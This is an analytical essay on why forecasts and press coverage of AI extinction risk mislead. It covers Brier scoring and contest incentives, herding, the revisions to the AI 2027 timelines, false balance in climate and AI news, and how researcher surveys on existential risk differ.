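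It is less clear what opinion about extinction would please a sponsor, because Amodei and Nadella, whose companies both fund research, wanted the public to believe very different things in 2023. Corporate money seems more likely to affect narrower questions, such as whether a product is safe or a bill is too strict. Neither group of researchers tested whether funding changed anyone's forecasts. Funding might also influence a professor whose laboratory depends on Coefficient Giving, since a funder that worries about catastrophe may be slower to renew a grant for someone who calls the worry baseless.

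### Why a scoring rule rewards honesty

In principle, forecasters can avoid these problems by letting someone grade their forecasts. The usual method for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

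Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *r*. With probability *p* the event happens and she scores (1 − *r*)². Otherwise she scores *r*². Her expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on what she reports. The term before it is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so she expects the best score when she reports exactly what she believes. This property makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The numbers below are for someone who believes the probability is 10%.

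| Report | Score if the event doesn't happen | Score if it happens | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.090 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.130 |

The penalty for shading a report from 10% to 1% is small, only 0.008 on average, so a modest outside reward could outweigh it.

### How a contest breaks the rule

A prize for the best score can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a hundred people all believe that an event has a 10% chance of happening, and whoever scores best on that one question wins, with ties sharing the prize. If everyone reports 10%, each can expect 1% of the prize. If one contestant reports 1% instead, her expected Brier score is worse than the others', but she has a 90% chance of winning the whole prize, because she beats everyone else if the event doesn't happen.

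The others will notice and lower their own reports. Once everyone reports 0%, they all tie whatever happens, so each can again expect only 1% of the prize. Any one of them then does better by switching to 100%, because a contestant who switches alone will win one time in ten. The contest settles when ninety people report 0% and ten report 100%. The ninety then share a 90% chance of winning and the ten share a 10% chance, so each contestant expects 1% of the prize and nobody gains by switching. An outsider would see a divided field, although all hundred contestants hold the same belief.

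The effect is weaker in real contests because they have many questions and contestants don't know each other's beliefs. But Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who care about beating each other will generally report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Organizers can avoid this by paying everyone according to their own score. For contests with a single winner, Jens Witkowski and colleagues have proposed a lottery in which each contestant's chance of winning rises in step with her score. Knowing how prizes were awarded therefore helps a reader interpret extreme forecasts from the top of a leaderboard.

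### Herding and boldness

Most professional forecasters never enter a contest, but their employers and readers still compare them with each other. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI will arrive before 2035, and all her colleagues publicly say it will arrive later. She has a 50% chance of losing her job if she alone is wrong, but only a 10% chance if everyone is wrong together. Her risk of dismissal is therefore 0.4 × 50% = 20% if she says what she believes and 0.6 × 10% = 6% if she agrees with her colleagues. She will be tempted to publish a forecast that she thinks is probably false.

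Economists call it herding when forecasters move their published forecasts toward the consensus. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon reported in 2000 that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after bold or inaccurate forecasts, and also stayed closer to the consensus. Herding makes experts look more united than they are. It also makes their agreement less informative, because ten forecasters who copied one another provide little more evidence than one.

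Someone who needs to be noticed has the opposite incentive. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum found in 1999 that the economic forecasters who strayed furthest from the consensus tended to work for firms that gained most from publicity. An independent consultant who agrees with everyone attracts no clients even if he is right. If he alone predicts a recession, he may become famous if it happens, and few people will remember if it doesn't. Junior academics have incentives like the analysts', while founders of forecasting organizations have incentives like the consultant's.

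A bold forecast can help a forecaster's career, as Kokotajlo's did. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that he published a year-by-year prediction called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, and that OpenAI hired him the following year. The prediction had held up well, so the hiring was also a reward for accuracy.

Herding is harder to spot because it looks the same as learning from well-informed colleagues. Eli Lifland, a superforecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has been unusually open about it. In 2021 his median forecast for AGI was 2060, and he assumed that people who worked on AI safety were biased towards early dates. In mid-2024 he moved his median from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time with people who expected AGI sooner. He says so in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published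 by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded.

A more recent case shows how much deference can matter. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) forecast when an AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Their simplest model starts from how much AI already speeds up those engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that they worked twice as fast with AI and that the milestone would come when they worked 20 times as fast. The gain over working without AI would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times their normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that is 21 months, which gives May 2028.

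Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that the excess was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, who thought growth was slower. With 3.6 months, the same calculation gives a date in late 2027, so deferring to colleagues moved the date by about half a year. Deferring may have been right, since employees of an AI company have reasons to overrate its products. That bias would affect the starting point of the calculation, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who acknowledge it, point out that it would not affect the doubling time unless it were growing.

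### Forecasts that nobody can score

If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to score forecasts of extinction. This matters for a forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is *p* and reports *r*. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the only part of her expected score that can affect her is (1 − *p*)*r*², which is lowest when *r* is zero, whatever she believes. A rule designed to reward honesty would therefore reward her for reporting no risk. She could also decide that the score doesn't matter and say whatever gets attention.

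Published estimates suggest that scoring barely restrains the people who make them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.99%, Musk at about 20%, and Amodei at 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. It also lists LeCun, who thinks such an outcome is much less likely than nuclear war. Hinton gives 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. Yampolskiy will never receive a score that separates 99.99% from 90%, so scoring doesn't discourage him from publishing the higher figure.

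People have tried to get around the problem with bets. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Paying up front lets the pessimist spend the money before the end he predicts. But the bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and an ordinary bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. A reader of a forum post about *AI 2027* made the same point about loans when he offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Someone who can borrow at a lower rate has little reason to take such a bet, however frightened he is.

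Another approach is to score people on questions that will have answers soon, such as how well models will do on a mathematics test next year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on such tests than those who expected it later. But two people can agree about the tests and disagree about AGI because one of them thinks test scores are weak evidence of ability at real work, so good scores on short-range questions are only partial evidence about a person's timeline. The Forecasting Research Institute's studies have also rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers, since those predictions can at least be checked.

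A timeline that covers a very wide range of dates causes a different problem. In August 2026, the three forecasters gave these dates for when coding would be automated.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

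The middle 80% of Lifland's forecast covers more than 43 years. He could say the milestone fell within his range if it came in 2028, 2045 or 2069, so critics would have little chance of showing he was wrong before he retired. Kokotajlo's forecast would probably look wrong if the milestone hadn't arrived by the summer of 2030.

Lifland's percentiles make his forecast more testable than it looks. He puts the chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2027 somewhere between 10% and 50%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Anyone can ask both for exact figures and score them in December 2027.

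### What *AI 2027* predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of these incentives because its authors published their probabilities, graded themselves and changed their minds several times in public. The scenario, released in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In one of its two endings, the company slows down in time, and in the other, the AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

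The forecasts behind the story were far less definite. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with the forecasting company FutureSearch to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at an AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. They assumed that no catastrophe, government or company would slow progress. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* gives the estimates, and Schwarz explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* which forecaster held each one.

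| Forecaster | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

None of these medians was 2027. The authors chose 2027 because it was the mode, the single most likely year. The mode comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, as these do. Alexander wrote on his blog that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and that readers might treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a four in five chance that events would move more slowly.

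The title conveyed none of this. Kokotajlo has said discussions with colleagues convinced him it should be short and contain the year. Yudkowsky, who also thinks AI will probably kill everyone, complained that the title traded credibility for short-term attention. Others involved thought a vaguer title would have reached fewer people. By the authors' count, almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. Kokotajlo now thinks "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title.

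Naming a year did serve an honest purpose, since a story with dates is easier to check than a vague warning. AI 2027 also said at the outset that it described one of many possible futures. But the note explaining that 2027 was a mode, meaning the single most likely year, came only in November 2025, after seven months of publicity.

### How newspapers reported a delay

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The *Irish Examiner*'s *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a story republished from the *Guardian*, said that he and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 for superintelligence.

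This compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one, which makes a forecaster seem to change his mind even if he hasn't. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. The AI Futures Project also complained that newspapers had implied its authors were once confident about 2027, and had attributed to Kokotajlo some results that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions. The *Irish Examiner* article even quoted Kokotajlo as saying that his timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published".

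The authors accept some of the blame. They had not displayed their old medians or their new modes prominently, so a journalist in a hurry had mainly the title to go on. The year 2027 also suited both the authors, who wanted a memorable story, and the newspapers, which wanted a short headline. A range of more than twenty years could therefore become a single year without anyone misleading readers on purpose.

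### How the authors changed their dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their median dates for AGI, meaning AI that at least matches top human experts. Some of the early figures are rough reconstructions.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
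| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo had become known for their story about 2027 and had good reason to defend it. But during 2025 both moved towards later dates, which is hard to explain as a search for attention. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that progress on the things they could measure was at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

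The forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April. By August it was November 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* says the forecasts drifted in 2025 towards the company's own later forecast, then snapped back.

The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put this kind of acceleration five months ahead of the story. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put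 the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

All the authors now think AI that can replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows it down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast of a 27% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is therefore out of date.

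The direction of a forecaster's revisions can be evidence of herding. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict which way her next revision will go, because if she could, she would make it now. The economist William Nordhaus pointed this out in 1987 and found that forecasters often revise in several small steps in the same direction. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Kokotajlo moved his timeline later four times in a row, then earlier three times in a row. If the direction of each move had been decided by a coin toss, a sequence with at most one change of direction would occur about 11% of the time. This is weak evidence that he was adjusting too slowly, perhaps to avoid looking fickle.

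Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, made a similar complaint about forecasters in general. Many of them moved their dates at once after METR's report, and he thought they should have moved them months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were progressing. That criticism is a little unfair, because an AI company's account of its own progress is the kind of claim Taylor told people to distrust, and it was reasonable to wait for an outside evaluator to check it. The forecasters may still have herded, though, since those who read the same report also read each other.

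The authors had motives for the November revision too. They want AI companies to pause, and the post that shortened their timelines also argued that a pause was urgent. But in 2025, when they were publishing later dates, they also wanted AI companies to be careful. They say in the longer text of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they may have been unconsciously biased towards estimates that confirmed their existing views, and that they mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers.

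In August the forecasters began describing what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically possible. This is clearer than their previous practice, because they had not agreed on whether to allow for a slowdown. Whatever its purpose, the change will also protect them from embarrassment. If Congress enacts something like Amodei's waiting period in 2027 and the forecast date passes, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

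If no slowdown comes, the forecasts can be scored at the end of 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can replace researchers by then at somewhat under 50%. Suppose he means 40%, and the authors' "likely" means 60%. If such an AI arrives, their Brier score will be 0.16 and his will be 0.36, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the scores will be reversed. One question can't show who is the better forecaster, but most people will remember this one because the authors put the year in their title.

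## Does news coverage make experts look more divided than they are?

Newspapers turned Kokotajlo's range of more than twenty years into a single date. They can also change how divided a whole field looks, because readers see only the few experts a reporter quotes. The usual complaint is false balance, or giving two sides equal room when the evidence or expert opinion is unequal. Researchers have measured this in news about climate change but have barely started on AI.

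### Why reporters quote both sides

Reporters need something new to report, and most opinions about AI risk are old. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he was repeating a warning others had already given. The warning became news because he resigned. Conflict also helps opinions get covered, since an article about two experts who contradict each other is livelier than one about ten who roughly agree.

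Most reporters also lack the time and training to work out which expert is right. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) cites earlier research that called balance "a surrogate for validity checks". If reporters quote an expert from each side, nobody can accuse them of picking the wrong one.

Quoting one expert and then looking for another who disagrees would badly misrepresent panel B from the first section, where nine experts put the risk at 1% and one puts it at 91%. A reporter who did this would always quote one expert from each side, while a reporter who called two experts at random would do so only 20% of the time. Readers of the first reporter's story couldn't tell whether the panel was split nine to one or five to five.

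Technology reporters also depend on companies for interviews, tips and early access to new models, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. Some editors encourage suspicion instead. In Qureshi's summary of an interview by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, a journalist who writes about AI says her editors almost always ask, "But isn't it just marketing?" She thinks they learned this suspicion from covering cryptocurrency, and that it is becoming a bias of its own.

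### Climate news from 1988 to 2002

Boykoff and Boykoff searched the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* for news stories about global warming. They found 3,543 and read a sample of 636, of which 340 discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming.

| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of the 340 articles |
|---|---|
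| Gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 53% |
| Gave both views but stressed the human contribution | 35% |
| Gave both views but stressed doubt about it | 6% |
| Gave only the view that humans contribute | 6% |

They compared these articles with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and judged that the second kind matched the science best. More than half the coverage therefore made scientists look evenly split when, by that standard, they largely agreed.

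In 1988 and 1989 most newspaper articles stressed the human contribution to climate change. Balanced articles overtook them in 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of sceptics became prominent. An industry plan leaked in 1998 proposed recruiting sympathetic scientists and training them to talk to the press, with a media budget of $600,000. The planners meant to measure their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. A company that wants to create doubt needs only a few scientists if reporters always look for a second side.

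The IPCC's position, which Boykoff and Boykoff used as a benchmark, changed more than their study suggests. The IPCC's 1990 report said that natural variability might still explain much of the warming so far, and the panel did not report a "discernible" human influence until its next full assessment, in the mid-1990s. Some of the balanced articles from the early 1990s were probably closer to the science of their day than the study allows.

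They also counted 78% of 367 articles as balanced on what to do about warming, and treated that as bias because scientists had called for immediate, compulsory action. *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, accepts that false balance was a problem but objects that this confuses scientific findings with what ought to be done. The objection applies to AI as well. Two researchers who both put the risk of extinction at 10% may disagree about whether to pause, and an article that quotes both of them on a pause isn't falsely balanced.

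### Whether readers can correct for it

Counting articles doesn't show what readers conclude from them. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether opposing quotations mislead people who already know how the experts are split.

In his main experiment, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economics and saw what percentages of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. They were divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that raising the minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed. About half the participants also read two short comments,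 one from an economist who agreed with the statement and one from an economist who didn't.

The comments made the economists look less united on statements they largely agreed about, even though the true percentages were on the same screen. People who read the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on statements that divided the economists.

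Koehler had found a similar effect in three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked each film and guessed its overall score. Those who also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews distinguished less sharply between acclaimed and mediocre films. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations in the first two experiments and 0.59 in the third, in which participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. These differences are small in practice. In the first experiment, the average guess for an acclaimed film was 88.4 out of 100 with the excerpts and 90.0 without them.

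The third experiment also showed that quotations can make experts look more united. Participants who read two typical excerpts, instead of two extreme ones, saw more agreement among the critics than participants who were shown only the tally.

Koehler's participants earned 25 cents each for reading about films and economics, and probably few had strong feelings about either. People with firm opinions about AI might ignore an expert they disagree with. But most news articles don't print a tally of expert opinion, so quotations may influence readers more than they did in the experiments.

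Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes later experiments in which people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that stressed the expert consensus. So describing how experts are split helps, though Koehler's results suggest it doesn't fully remove the effect.

### Whom reporters quote about AI

Nobody seems to have repeated Boykoff and Boykoff's count for AI risk. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) says there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people discuss AI. Existing studies mostly measure sources, topics and tone, which are only indirect evidence of how divided the experts look.

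News stories about AI seem to quote company employees more than anyone else. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies. Reporters tended to call company employees "experts" and to present academics and campaigners as sceptics, whatever they had said. The study covered one newspaper over three months, and Barakat doesn't say how many articles she analysed. She works for The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology and would like reporters to quote more people from outside the industry.

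An older British study, the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, found a smaller share. In 2018 it examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry* reports that nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products and announcements, and that a third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers.

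When reporters rely heavily on companies as sources, readers hear less from experts with no financial stake in the outcome, but that alone doesn't make experts look more or less divided. In 2023, a reporter who quoted only Amodei and Nadella would have shown a sharp disagreement about AGI, while one who quoted only signatories of the extinction statement would have shown none.

A few reporters can also strongly influence which experts readers hear from. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study of 3,098 articles from four British and American outlets over 11 years. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of them.

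Extinction used to be a minor topic in news about AI, making up only a small share of the harms in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers news from 27 countries. Results like this depend on which outlets researchers include. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), for example, almost a quarter of the American articles came from *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider*, whose readers mainly want to know about companies and markets.

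*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), the most recent large study, measures tone. It used two language models to identify the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from twelve English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were about 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. But North American news is often negative about other subjects too. About 33% of its articles on AI were negative, compared with about 41% of its other articles.

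When Piper and Pearman controlled for each article's overall tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5 points. This adjustment may remove too much, since an article can be negative because it warns about AI. The comparison with other subjects is more convincing and suggests that American newspapers were not singling AI out. But the sample ends in September 2024, two years before extinction became front-page news.

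### The coverage of September 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September, and his post had more than 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Forlini's (2026) headline, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, kept that date. Williamson's (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, and Leong's (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, made it six years later. Leong's headline also called Coxon a safety researcher, although he had worked on training models. Someone who saw Forlini's and Leong's headlines could have thought that two researchers disagreed about the date.

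Many outlets collected warnings from AI insiders. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted two of Coxon's senior colleagues who agreed with him. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) added Geoffrey Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, and quoted nobody who disagreed. On 10 September the news site Zeteo published *The AI Apocalypse*, a list of nine worried researchers and executives.

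Zeteo's list makes the experts look unanimous. All nine people on it worked, or had worked, at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and most had come forward in response to Coxon's post. Colleagues who weren't worried had less reason to reply. If the three companies employed 5,000 researchers between them, nine would be fewer than one in 500, so Zeteo could have compiled the same list whether 1% or 90% of those researchers were alarmed. Zeteo's sarcastic captions mocked the nine for speaking up so late or for staying in their jobs, which gave readers a reason to doubt their motives but not to think that other experts disagreed.

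The columns that dismissed the warnings gave the opposite impression. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, called extinction a "completely unsubstantiated claim" from people without the credentials to make it, and blamed media that depend on advertising for spreading it. A reader who saw only this column would think that no serious expert was worried. Yet Hinton, who has a Turing Award, told the BBC that week that a 10% risk of extinction seemed a reasonable estimate. Bode also described the fear as being about software gaining human-level awareness, but Coxon had warned about superintelligence, which could be dangerous without being conscious. Subscriptions can also give writers a reason to be dramatic, and Bode's column asks readers for paid ones.

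The computer scientist Cal Newport made a more substantial objection in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI have no idea how to build machines too capable to control. Other experts can dispute this claim about the technology without discussing anyone's age or salary. Some columnists mixed the two approaches. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* called the episode "an op" but said people should still take the concerns seriously.

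The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported a disagreement between scientists at AI companies and a Pentagon official who dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The official's view matters because the government can regulate AI, but it is little evidence of how much experts disagree. A headline that contrasts the two can still make readers think the experts are divided.

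### Zeteo's two essays

Five days after its list, Zeteo published the first of two essays that its editor described as "from each side of this contentious issue". In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026), Nate Soares of MIRI argued that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, everyone will most likely die. The next day, technology critic and podcast host Paris Marx replied in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) that people should be wary of such warnings from the industry. Zeteo put both essays behind a paywall after the opening paragraphs, so non-subscribers saw two opposing headlines and a note about two sides, but little of either argument.

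Pairing two essays implies an even split and leaves out most of the views between "probably everyone will die" and "the industry is exaggerating to make money". Soares himself describes a weaker view, that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction, and says it has "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. Those words link to Zeteo's own list of nine people, so people chosen because they were alarmed are used as evidence of what researchers in general believe.

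The pairing is also uneven in expertise, since Soares works on the problem professionally and Marx is a critic of the industry. Zeteo could have asked a sceptical AI researcher such as Yann LeCun to argue that the danger is remote, and Marx to argue that companies profit from the fear. These are separate claims, because companies could profit from the fear even if the danger is real.

Zeteo can reasonably reply that it published the essays to test two arguments, not to represent a field. It had also just run a piece featuring nine people who were alarmed, so readers of all three pieces would have seen ten worried people and one who wasn't, while those who read only the essays would have seen an even split.

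### Why false balance is harder to diagnose for AI

Koehler cites studies in which about 97% of climate scientists, and of the relevant papers, supported the view that humans are warming the planet. Critics of climate coverage can therefore show that a programme misleads its audience about expert opinion if it gives half its time to the other 3%. AI has no agreed figure of this kind, and AI researchers' survey answers vary depending on the question.

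One difficulty is that experts assign a probability to AI causing extinction rather than simply accepting or rejecting the claim, so the split depends on which probability a reporter uses as the cutoff. Panel B shows how much the cutoff can change the split.

| Claim | Members of panel B who agree |
|---|---|
| The risk is above 0.5% | 10 of 10 |
| The risk is above 5% | 1 of 10 |
| The risk is above 95% | none |

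A reporter could truthfully write that all ten experts on the panel think the risk is too high to ignore, or that nine of the ten don't think it is above 5%. Giving both sides equal time would be false balance under either framing, but it would favour the sceptics if the question was whether the risk can be ignored, and the one alarmed expert if the question was whether it is above 5%.

People also disagree about who counts as an expert. Employees of AI companies have seen unreleased models but have a financial stake in the outcome. Academics are more independent but may know less about the newest systems, and safety specialists usually chose the field because they were already worried. Climate reporters could rely on the IPCC to settle most of these disagreements. The nearest equivalent for AI is the international report by Bengio and colleagues, which reviews the evidence but doesn't give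 a probability of extinction that reporters could use as a standard.

In Koehler's main experiment, opposing comments did little to distort people's view of expert opinion when the experts were divided. If AI researchers are divided about extinction, Zeteo's essays probably misled few people about the extent of their disagreement. But the essays made the field look much more divided than it is if nine in ten researchers agree with Soares, or with Marx.

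A critic who doesn't know the true split can still check whether each person quoted is typical of those who share their view, and whether the two are answering the same question. Zeteo's pair does poorly on both checks. An editor can also explain how she chose the people she published, but that may not be enough, because Koehler told his participants exactly how he had chosen the comments and they still underestimated the agreement.

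## How much do AI researchers disagree, according to surveys?

Critics of climate coverage could compare newspaper reports with the known split of opinion among scientists. For AI, the nearest equivalent is large surveys of researchers, but two of the largest seem to contradict each other.

In 2024, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In the resulting paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, over half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The same year, a team at University College London asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed questionnaires from 4,260 people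 and reported that only 3% answered existential risk.

Both figures can be right, because a researcher can think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about something else. Similarly, a homeowner might think there is a 10% chance that a flood will one day destroy her house, but worry more about the damp in her kitchen. So 52 of 100 researchers could put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, while only 3 of those 52 call it their greatest worry.

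The combination is still odd, since most people would consider a 10% chance of extinction far worse than a certainty of more fake news. Some researchers may expect any catastrophe to come long after they are dead. Others may have written down 10% without believing it firmly enough to worry. The second explanation would be a reason to take the 10% less seriously, but nobody can tell which is right without asking the same people both questions.

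Ananya Karanam, a member of the UCL team, drew a stronger conclusion than the 3% figure supports. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not". But the team asked each researcher for only one worry, so those who named something else may also have been concerned about existential threat.

### What the 3% counts

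The UCL question was open-ended, and 3,718 people answered it. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, which the team then cut to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Malicious use was the largest, with 10.6% of answers. Misuse had 9.9%, misinformation 8.8% and the effect on jobs 7.1%. Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, which O'Donovan and colleagues round down to 3% in their summary.

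The answers are split into 51 categories, so few categories can be large. The published percentages add up to about 137% because some answers count more than once. The average category therefore holds about 2.7% of answers, and existential risk is slightly above that. It would be just as accurate to write that only 4% of AI researchers worry most about privacy.

The total also depends on which categories one adds together. O'Donovan and colleagues combine four to report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. They split worries about powerful AI between five categories and don't combine them.

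| Categories included | Share of answers, at most |
|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| The above, plus disempowerment | 4.4% |
| The above, plus alignment and control | 8.4% |
| The above, plus advanced AI and safety | 12.0% |

These are upper limits, since one answer may appear in several categories. Disempowerment should be counted in any comparison with AI Impacts, which asked about it in the same question as extinction. It is less clear whether to count alignment and control. One person in that category worried about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether its aims match ours, which could lead to anything from unfair loans to catastrophe. Even at 12%, about seven in eight researchers gave some other worry, so the UCL team is right that most researchers think first of something else.

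The answers also varied with whether people thought AGI was inevitable. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that it is and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not, while 2% and 10% respectively worried most about hype. Part of the disagreement about AI's dangers is therefore about whether AGI will ever exist.

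### How AI Impacts asked about extinction

AI Impacts has run almost the same survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *FAQ*, written by Grace, explains the method using the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on risk would not affect whether they answered. AI Impacts announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid people $50 each.

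Every respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| Chance of AI causing human extinction or similar disempowerment | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|
| At any time | 5% |
| Because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% |
| Within the next 100 years | 5% |

The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate is twice as high. The groups were randomly allocated, so they are unlikely to have held very different views to begin with. Perhaps a catastrophe is easier to imagine when the question gives a cause. People also favour round numbers, so a small shift of opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

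The median was again 5% on a separate question to all participants about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts reported that, across the four questions, a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more. Anyone quoting "over half" from the 2024 round should therefore also quote the question's wording.

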